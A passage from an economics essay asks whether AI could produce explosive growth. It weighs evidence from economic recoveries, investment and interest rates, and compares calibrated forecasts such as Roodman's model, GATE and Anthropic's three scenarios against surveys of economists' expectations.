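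With increasing returns and depreciation, a critical size can separate decline from takeoff. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, shows that an economy below this size shrinks because depreciation exceeds investment, while a larger one grows faster and faster. Suppose the economy with output proportional to K^1.25 and a capital-output ratio of 3 loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. If it invests 25% of its output, it would have to lose 87% of its capital to fall into decline. If it invests only 16%, a 23% loss is enough.

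Roodman also simulated an economy with four inputs that all respond to output: technology, capital, population and education. He ran the simulation twice, changing the starting amounts of three of the inputs by about 0.3%. With the higher amounts, the economy grew slowly for thousands of years and exploded around 1800. With the lower amounts, it fell into a poverty trap. He chose the starting values to produce this contrast, so the simulation doesn't show how close the real world came to such a trap. But it does show that, near a critical point, a tiny disturbance can have much larger consequences than a delay of a year or two.

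### Hammond's argument from recoveries

In his Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond accepts that growth partly feeds on itself but argues that this feedback has limits. Without limits, he writes, national incomes would diverge and temporary shocks would permanently reduce output. Instead, economies recover rapidly from real shocks. He concludes that growth is ultimately limited by technology and institutions, which he treats as external to the model.

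This argument assumes that lasting damage and accelerating growth go together. They often do not, as four of the economies discussed so far show:

| Economy | Growth in the long run | After a loss of 10% of its capital |
|---|---|---|
| People and machines produce together | 3% | Half the gap closes in 13 years |
| Machines do all the work, land receives 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year | 20% | Half the gap closes in about 55 years |
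| Machines do all the work, without a fixed input, and technology improves steadily | Accelerates | The gap stays at 10% |
| The same, but richer economies also improve technology faster | Accelerates to a singularity | The gap widens |

The economy with land grows more than six times as fast as today's, yet the effects of capital losses still fade in it, so evidence that shocks fade would not rule out a takeoff. At most, it would count against the cases in the last two rows.

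Even an economy on an accelerating path can recover quickly from a shock to only one of its inputs. In Kremer's model of accelerating population growth, for example, the survivors of a plague keep their knowledge and land. Each has more land to farm, so the population can grow back to the size that existing technology can feed. The only lasting effect is a delay in technical progress, because fewer people were alive to invent things during the recovery. This delay would be almost impossible to see in historical data.

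Hammond's other evidence, the convergence of national incomes, is mixed. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, recounts that William Baumol found that poorer countries caught up with richer ones between 1870 and 1979. Other economists pointed out that this had happened only since the Second World War, and that the data included only countries that had successfully industrialised. In a much broader sample for 1960 to 1985, poor countries grew no faster on average than rich ones.

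Romer used the Philippines to show how badly the simplest Solow model fits these data. In 1960, output per worker there was about a tenth of the American level. If both countries had the same technology and labour had an exponent of 0.6, capital in the Philippines would have been so scarce, and so productive, that the United States would have needed a saving rate about 30 times higher to grow as fast. The American investment rate was at most twice the Philippine rate. Either diminishing returns are weaker than the model assumes or the two countries used very different technology. Hammond favours the second explanation, noting that migrants from poor countries close more than 40% of the wage gap as soon as they arrive in the United States.

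However, that explanation weakens Hammond's argument from recoveries. If a country catches up mainly by adopting better technology from abroad, how fast it catches up depends on how quickly knowledge spreads. Convergence then, in Romer's words, "tell[s] us nothing about the exponents on capital and labor". Hammond cannot easily treat technology as the main reason countries differ and also treat their recoveries as a measure of the returns to capital.

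### Evidence from wars and depressions

The American record fits Hammond's description best. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American output per head since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast would have been only about 5% too high, despite the Great Depression and the Second World War. In an economy where losses last, the Depression should have left output well below the old trend, unless later gains happened to offset the loss.

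Jones's formal tests are less informative about shocks than the comparison with the old trend, because they concern growth rates rather than the level of output. He found that when growth is unusually high or low in one year, only about a quarter of the deviation carries over into the next. But if output falls by 10% in a single year and then grows at its normal rate again, growth has recovered completely while the loss in output is permanent. The constant-returns economy in the first table behaves this way, so a quick return to normal growth is not evidence against it.

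A steady trend in one country is consistent with other interpretations. Average growth was almost the same in 1880–1929 as in 1950–1987, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to +1.9 percentage points. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones himself called the constant trend only an approximation. In his data, growth averaged 1.75% in 1870–1929 and 1.95% in 1950–1994.

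In 1986, by contrast, Romer took rising American growth as support for increasing returns. In the figures he used, growth per head rose from 0.6% a year in 1800–1840 to 2.5% in 1960–1978. But much of the rise came before 1880, and growth after 1970 fell back to about 1.7%. The long record is compatible with acceleration in the nineteenth century but shows little sign of it in the twentieth.

The countries that suffered most in the Second World War offer a possible direct test. Jones compared average growth in 1950–1987 with growth in 1900–1929 and found a statistically significant increase in Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Growth also rose significantly in Australia, although the war did much less damage there. Japan's growth was 4 percentage points higher than in the earlier period, and it then slowed by about 1.8 points per decade. Jones suggests that factories and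 equipment were so scarce after the war that new ones were extremely productive, and that American aid under the Marshall Plan helped European countries buy them. Growth slowed as these countries rebuilt, which is what we would expect from diminishing returns.

However, rebuilding alone can't easily explain the size of Japan's boom. An extra 4 percentage points of annual growth for 37 years raises output more than fourfold. In the Solow economy with a capital exponent of a third, rebuilding could produce that gain only if Japan had started with less than 2% of its normal capital stock. Even if the exponent were two thirds, because skills count as capital too, Japan would have had to start with about a ninth of its normal stock. Most of the boom must have had other causes, and adopting foreign technology is the obvious candidate. The war-damaged countries also received capital from abroad,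 but the world as a whole could not do so after a global disaster.

Bombing destroys buildings and machines, but most of the people who know how to use and rebuild them survive, which makes recovery unusually easy. Fast reconstruction after a war therefore mainly shows that capital recovers when labour and knowledge remain.

Financial crises, by contrast, destroy no factories. Output can still stay below its old trend after a crisis without increasing returns, because firms may have cancelled research or gone out of business and taken useful knowledge with them, and in Solow's model a one-time loss of technology never fades. A loss that stays the same size could come from that model or from constant returns. A slowly shrinking loss would fit the semi-endogenous case. Only a loss that kept growing in percentage terms, without further shocks, would point to increasing returns, and it would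 be hard to distinguish from a country falling behind for other reasons.

### A better test of past returns

Permanent changes in investment are better evidence about returns to capital than recoveries from temporary shocks are. With constant returns to capital, an economy that invests a larger share of its output grows faster for as long as it keeps doing so. Jones's 1995 tests contradict this prediction. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in equipment rose from 3.4% to 9.8% of output in Japan and from 4.4% to 7.2% in the United States, but growth in both countries stayed the same or fell.

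He also estimated that when a country permanently raises total investment by one percentage point of output, output per head rises by about 1.1% in total, and the boost to growth is negligible after about six years. A more cautious estimate, which allows for the effect of growth on investment, is eight years. In Solow's model, the same change would raise output per head by 1.3% if capital's exponent is a quarter and by 2% if it is a third.

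These estimates strongly suggest that returns to capital were diminishing in the economies Jones studied. They even imply somewhat faster adjustment than the Solow model, in which half the gap remains after 13 years. So Hammond's conclusion about bounded returns holds for the twentieth century, and these estimates are better evidence for it than rapid recoveries are.

Forecasters who expect AI to cause a takeoff agree with him about that period, since they expect AI itself to raise the returns.

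### What past recoveries can tell us about AI labour

In every recovery in these data, human labour was outside the feedback between output and investment. A country could lose half its factories and still have most of its workers, whose number did not depend on how much the factories produced. In an economy run by AI labour, the workers would be part of the capital stock, so destroying a tenth of all machines, including the data centres, would also destroy a tenth of the labour.

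The software would probably survive, because companies can keep copies of it in many places, and so would most scientific knowledge. But in the economy where machines do everything and Y = A·K, this would not help the economy catch up the way surviving workers and their skills did after past wars. Each remaining machine produces as much as before, so capital grows at its old rate and the 10% gap stays open. If technology depends on output, the smaller economy also does less research, and the gap widens.

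Human labour could still be such an anchor if AI left some essential tasks to people. In the economies with bottlenecks from the previous section, additional machines eventually add little to output. Losing some machines would make the rest more productive, so investors would replace the lost ones. Whether capital losses would fade after AI and whether growth would keep accelerating therefore both depend on how much of the work machines can take over.

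Before about 1880, labour responded to output, as it would in an economy with AI workers, so in that respect the period is a closer comparison than the twentieth century. But food production depended on land, and new generations took decades to grow up. When a population recovers after a plague, it shows that people can return to a limit set by land and technology. We can infer little from this about an economy that can build its workers in factories and is not close to any comparable limit.

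### Roodman's model of random history

Roodman built a model of world history in which shocks never fade. He wanted to know how likely large changes in growth are if one ignores everything particular about the present and uses only the long-run record. In informal terms, he assumes that the growth rate of world output is

s·Y^B + δ + a random shock

where Y is output, B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy and δ stands for influences such as depreciation. If B is zero, growth does not depend on size. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster.

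The random shocks arrive continuously and can be good or bad. Because later growth depends on output, each shock affects all the growth that follows. Histories that start from the same point can therefore diverge widely, and in some of them an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. When economists had previously fitted curves to long-run growth, they had usually added random errors afterwards, without working out how an early shock would affect growth centuries later.

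Roodman estimates B at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, ignoring δ. Starting from its 2019 level, output in the model becomes infinite in a median year of 2047. The probability that it never does is about one in 10^69.

Even in this model, a single shock changes the date of the singularity only modestly. Without randomness and depreciation, a 10% loss of output lengthens the remaining time by 6%. That would have been a delay of less than two years in 2019 and about 700 years in 10,000 BC, when growth was much slower.

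The near-certainty of the explosion deserves little trust. The probability is calculated on the assumption that the equation and its parameters stay the same, so it leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman himself says that the prediction conflicts with the laws of physics and fits poorly with the steady growth of the past two centuries. The model's random shocks are also probably too large. More than half of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions for them, but only about a fifth should if the shocks were the right size. Roodman had to tie the size of the shocks to the rest of the equation to solve it, and he warns that this could cause such errors.

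The model contains only one quantity, which is its most important limitation for studying recoveries. A loss of machines is therefore the same as a loss of ideas, and there is no separate workforce whose growth could return output to its earlier path. Shocks last in the model because of how Roodman set up the equation, so it is not evidence that they last in reality.

The demographic transition may be a simple explanation for the steady recent growth. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's account for general readers, also describes this transition. In a comment on a forum copy, readers objected that a model based on population stopped working when richer people no longer had more children, which they thought naturally happens to models of early growth. Roodman would reply that no convincing theory yet explains why growth has been so constant since then. American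 population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth per head remained remarkably steady.

Roodman's theoretical argument is stronger than his forecast. He extends Solow's point about exactly constant returns to economies with several inputs, showing that if all the inputs respond to output, growth can continue at a constant rate only with an exact combination of parameters. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it has recently appeared, and that it could even collapse, for instance if growth used up essential natural resources.

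### A shock or a different economy

Whether past recoveries are relevant to AI depends on what kind of change AI is. If AI makes people 20% more productive and changes nothing else, it is a one-time gain. The economy would adjust to it with the same returns and limits as before, so evidence on how economies adjusted to past gains and losses would be useful.

If AI systems can replace workers, they raise the exponent a, which is a lasting change rather than a temporary shock. An economy has no tendency to recover from such a change. The closest precedent is the end of the link between output and population in the richer countries around 1880. That was also a lasting change in the set of inputs that accumulate, and nobody expects those countries to return to the earlier pattern just because they recover from wars.

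Suppose, however, that the change is temporary. AI systems do all the work in the Solow economy for ten years, and the capital stock grows by 20% a year instead of 3%. People then shut the systems down permanently. If technology has stayed on its old path, the economy has 4.6 times as much capital as it would otherwise have had. People can use all of it, so output is 66% above its old path, but they cannot maintain that much capital. The output gain falls to 37% after 13 years and to 6% after 50. Any new technology the AI systems had discovered would remain and raise output permanently.

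## What calibrated models forecast, and what evidence would tell them apart

Forecasts from models of these mechanisms differ by a factor of more than a hundred. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. At the high end, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in a simulation by Epoch AI.

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's simulation model, and *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports its predictions. The newest forecasts are in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and AI specialists what they expect instead of building a model.

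| Forecast | Date | Growth or gain | Assumed | Derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | 0.07 points a year of extra productivity growth | Which tasks AI takes on, and the savings | Productivity |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower scenario | 2060 | Income per person 13% higher than with constant growth | Machines improve and spread as in the past | Research, automation, output |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI progress | 2050 | US growth of 3.5% a year | What AI can do in 2030 | Nothing (respondents' judgement) |
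| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | 2030 | US output 1.6%, 8% or 32% higher than without AI | AI's abilities, use and savings | Output, wages, unemployment |
| *GATE*, default settings | 2027 | World growth of 23% a year | Computing needed to automate everything | Investment, automation, output |
| Davidson and colleagues' simulation | Within six years | Infinite output | AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks | The date |

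### Adding up the tasks

Acemoglu's method is a form of accounting. Korinek and colleagues use a version of it in which the gain in productivity is roughly

labour's share of income × share of labour's tasks that AI affects × share of those on which firms use it × saving per task

The most modest scenario gives a gain of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.7%, by 2030. Acemoglu's figure of 0.07 percentage points a year adds up to the same gain over a decade.

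According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu's figure is low because he thinks most tasks now exposed to AI are either of little value or tasks that AI can't yet do reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used more optimistic inputs and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, while OECD economists estimated 0.25 to 0.6. Aghion and Bunel say the gains will probably be temporary unless AI also produces new ideas.

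In this kind of accounting, AI technology comes from outside the model and AI labour does not accumulate, so the result is a level effect whatever inputs one chooses. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore evidence about how much a given set of AI tools will achieve in ten years. It isn't evidence against models in which output pays for more AI workers, because the calculation excludes that possibility.

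The inputs have also changed since 2024. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14% of labour's tasks and that firms use it on a tenth of those. Under their assumed range of savings, productivity would already be 0.25–0.4% higher, compared with about 0.15% after two years at the pace Acemoglu forecast. The comparison is rough because the 14% comes from how people use Anthropic's Claude models and the savings are assumptions based on trials.

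### How GATE works

GATE simulates a planner who divides the world's output among consumption, computers, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how many tasks AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing.

The key quantity is effective compute, the stock of computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of software. Hardware and software research both follow the idea production function, with research effort measured in money. Unlike better chip designs, which improve only new computers, better software also improves those already in use. If software doubles in efficiency over a year while 30% of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete, effective compute still grows by 40% without any new chips. Expanding the hardware quickly is disproportionately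 expensive because a chip factory takes about two years to build.

The planner uses some of the effective compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Automation stays at its initial level until the largest run passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase in the run's compute automates the same number of tasks until none are left. For example, if full automation takes 100,000 times as much compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a fifth of the tasks that people did at the start.

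Running the systems creates what *GATE* calls digital workers. The number of them on each task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute needed to match one person. To some extent, the planner can reduce training by running a smaller system for longer. In one example, a hundredfold increase in running time has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training.

People and digital workers are perfect substitutes within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only about 0.61, so the tasks still done by people limit output. Higher output funds more computers and research, which raise output further.

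AI labour therefore accumulates in GATE, and AI technology responds to output. All other technology stays constant, so AI does not speed up research in the rest of the economy. As automation nears completion, the economy comes to resemble Y = A·K, but only temporarily, because the model includes physical limits on computing. Hardware is capped at the computing power of nearly seven quadrillion Nvidia H100 chips, the number *GATE* estimates 1% of the Earth's sunlight could power. Software efficiency has a ceiling too. The number of digital workers therefore eventually stops growing, which makes the boom an enormous level effect.

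### Which settings drive GATE's results

With the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50–70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho were surprised by these results and concluded that bottlenecks matter less than sceptics think.

But GATE's growth is so fast because AI takes over tasks so quickly, and the share of tasks that AI can do does not by itself explain the growth rate. If AI did 30% of tasks for free and all workers moved to the others, effective labour would rise about 2.5-fold, by the earlier formula for a one-time gain, and then stop rising. For 20% growth to last, machines would have to keep taking over about 8% of the remaining human tasks each year, nearly five times the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past.

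The speed of automation depends mainly on how far full automation is above the threshold and how much the planner invests. In the default run, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The $500 billion pledged for OpenAI's Stargate data centres would be about 0.5% of world output even if OpenAI spent it all in one year.

Three optional settings make the model's forecasts more conservative. With them, AI developers don't capture the full benefits of their research, investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers can't change jobs. When all three are on, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. The first two together lower the initial investment to 15% of world output, which is still far above the actual figure.

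Potlogea and Ho call the 23% growth forecast for 2027 extremely unlikely and admit that they can't fully explain the gap between the model's investment and actual investment. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as good a reason to distrust the model's dates, because the early growth it forecasts depends on investment that nobody made. Even the cautious settings also keep the optimistic assumption that AI can do everything, which holds in every simulation even if some investors in the model doubt it.

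### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues assume three paths for the American economy and calculate the consequences of each. They don't try to predict how AI will develop. In the table, the first four rows are assumptions and the rest are results.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
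| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Growth of output | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital's share of income | 41% | 44% | 55% |
| Return on capital after depreciation | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

AI progress thus comes from outside the model. General technology does depend on output, because a share of output goes to research, but by 2030 this adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas even in the extreme scenario. New ideas also do not improve AI, so the model cannot produce a singularity. The paper treats its estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a lower bound.

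Growth reaches 15% in the extreme scenario because AI's share of labour's tasks rises quickly, from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030. If we count only the work that AI does alone, it takes over almost 9% of the remaining human tasks a year, close to the rate implied by GATE. AI can do only cognitive work in this model, which is about 62% of the total. Growth would fall again once AI had taken over that work, unless robots began to do the rest. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots.

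Productivity accounts for less than half of the 32% gain in output. Most of the rest comes from a capital stock 56% larger than it would have been without AI. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital, without tracking saving. This may be the extreme scenario's weakest assumption. The capital stock is worth three and a half years of output and has to grow by 56% in three and a half years, so the economy would have to invest an extra 56% of the no-AI level of output every year, on top of the quarter it needs to invest anyway.

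Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not supply so much capital, but they argue that AI mostly needs computers, which the world market can finance and companies can build in a year or two. If the capital supply is less responsive (1% instead of 3%), output is 21% higher instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% below its no-AI path instead of 10% above it.

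Charles Jones is an author of both these scenarios and the forecast of a 13% gain by 2060. The substantial scenario would produce more than half of that gain thirty years earlier. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the scenarios have no probabilities attached, but Jones and his co-authors wrote in September 2026 that they could not rule out any of the three scenarios.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

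Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with an excellent record and members of the public. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents made forecasts for the American economy, first overall and then for three levels of AI ability in 2030:

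- In the slow scenario, AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

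An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The survey included a reminder that regulation and habit could delay the use of AI.

In every group, the median overall forecast was 2.5% growth a year. If progress is rapid, the experts expect growth of around 4% by 2050. Taken separately, the economists expect slightly less, 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). They also expect 55% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, down from about 62%, and attribute roughly half of the decline to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey's organisers, reports that economists give the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

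The economists' forecasts are far below what the takeoff models predict under similar assumptions. Wladawsky-Berger calculates that 3.5% growth would make the American economy about 25% larger by 2050 than 2.5% growth would. Anthropic's extreme scenario exceeds that 25% gain by 2030, even without robots. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, 3.5% growth with a constant workforce means that machines take over about 2.5% of the remaining human tasks each year. The economists seem to expect firms to automate only slightly faster than in the past, even when machines can already do most of the work at no extra cost.

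Forecasts differ much less between AI specialists and economists than within each group. Most of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and only a little is about how soon it will arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a figure of 5.2% for the share of the variation that lies between the AI scenarios. Knowing how capable AI will be in 2030 would therefore settle very little of the dispute. The economists are also unsure of their own forecasts. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives a range of 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 under rapid AI progress.

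Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about which tasks AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the answers into their model, the median result was 5.3% growth in 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.5%. The surveys took place more than five months apart, so opinions may have changed. But people may also hold beliefs about AI that, in a standard model, imply much faster growth than they expect.

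### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of an approaching singularity in ordinary economic statistics. If computers can replace other inputs ever more easily, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and growth in the capital stock, output and productivity should accelerate. Nordhaus found most of these signs missing and concluded that a singularity was not near.

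Recent data give little reason to change that conclusion. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek still found that growth was not accelerating. Capital earns about 40% of American income. Labour's share fell by just over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. At that pace, the 15-point shift in Anthropic's extreme scenario would take well over a century. Computers, which should be gaining importance fastest, earn a smaller share of income than they did in the late 1990s.

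However, the tests may give little warning. Suppose that AI hardware makes up 1% of the capital stock and doubles in value every year, while all other capital grows by 2% a year. The total stock grows by 3% in the first year, which looks normal, but by 9% in the fourth year and 24% in the sixth.

A rising capital share is also an ambiguous sign of takeoff. It reaches 55% in Anthropic's extreme scenario, although that model rules out a singularity. In Trammell and Korinek's case of automated machine-building, growth accelerates while labour may keep a constant share of income. The capital share is a better measure of how much work is moving from people to machines than of whether growth will keep accelerating.

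### Investment and interest rates

Investment should rise before output does, because firms have to build AI workers before they can produce anything with them. In the extreme scenario, investment would have to rise from about a quarter of output to well over half within a few years. The substantial scenario needs extra investment of roughly 14% of output a year, and the modest one about 2%. If total investment is still near a quarter of output in 2028, the extreme scenario will be almost impossible to reach by 2030. A boom in data centres alone would not confirm it, since a Solow economy can also have an investment boom.

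Real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, would show what investors expect. The earlier formula for saving can be turned round to give the return that people require:

return = impatience + η × growth of consumption

With impatience of 2% and η equal to 2, consumption growth of 2% implies a return of 6%, and growth of 15% implies a return of 32%. The return in Anthropic's extreme scenario is only 8.3% because the model does not yet link returns to consumption growth. Korinek and colleagues say that adding this link could raise the return substantially. Capital would then be harder to obtain than they assume, and output would probably rise less.

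Comparing short-term and long-term interest rates could also help distinguish a burst of growth from a lasting takeoff. If people expect 30% growth for five years and 3% afterwards, growth averages 7.5% over thirty years, and a thirty-year loan should pay about 17%. If they expect 30% growth throughout, it should pay 62%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a short burst would raise short-term rates much more than long-term ones. Low rates would show only that investors do not expect a takeoff, and investors can be wrong.

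### Automation of research and of other work

The share of research that AI does matters mainly for models with a research feedback loop. Anthropic's figure of 26% for its own AI research shows that this share can rise quickly, but it does not measure the returns to research. If AI came to do nearly all software research and software improved no faster on the same hardware, that would be strong evidence against a software explosion. If software did improve much faster, Anthropic's scenarios would be too conservative, because they include no feedback from research to AI.

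For the economy as a whole, the most useful single number would be the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, because the forecasts imply very different values for it.

| Observation | Recent reading | Would count against slow forecasts | Would count against fast forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining human tasks automated per year | 1.7% (average for 1950–2023) | 8% or more | About 2%, although AI can do most tasks cheaply |
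| Capital's share of income | About 40%, rising by 0.1 points a year | A rise of several points a year | No change after AI has taken over a quarter of labour's tasks |
| Total investment | About a quarter of output in Anthropic's model without AI | Half of output or more | No increase, although AI workers are cheap and capable |
| AI's share of AI research | 26% at one company | Much faster progress on the same hardware | Nearly full automation without faster progress |
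| Growth of US output | 2.4% in 2025 | More than 5% for several years | Below 4%, although machines do most work |

Several entries in the last column apply only once AI can do most work. Slow growth before then is evidence against forecasts of when AI will reach that point, such as GATE's default dates, but not against the claim that full automation would cause a takeoff.

Measuring automation is also difficult. Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's judgement for their 1.7% figure, and surveys of AI use can be misleading. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, but most used it for few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues estimate actual use at only a tenth of the tasks that AI affects.

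Today's growth and employment figures are compatible with all three of Anthropic's scenarios, which start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek and colleagues expect that which scenario the economy is following may become clearer within a year or two. Even 15% growth in 2030 would not show whether growth will keep accelerating, since a one-time wave of automation could produce it just as easily as the start of a lasting acceleration. To tell the two apart, economists would have to see whether machines keep taking over the remaining work, including physical work, after the easiest cognitive tasks have been automated.
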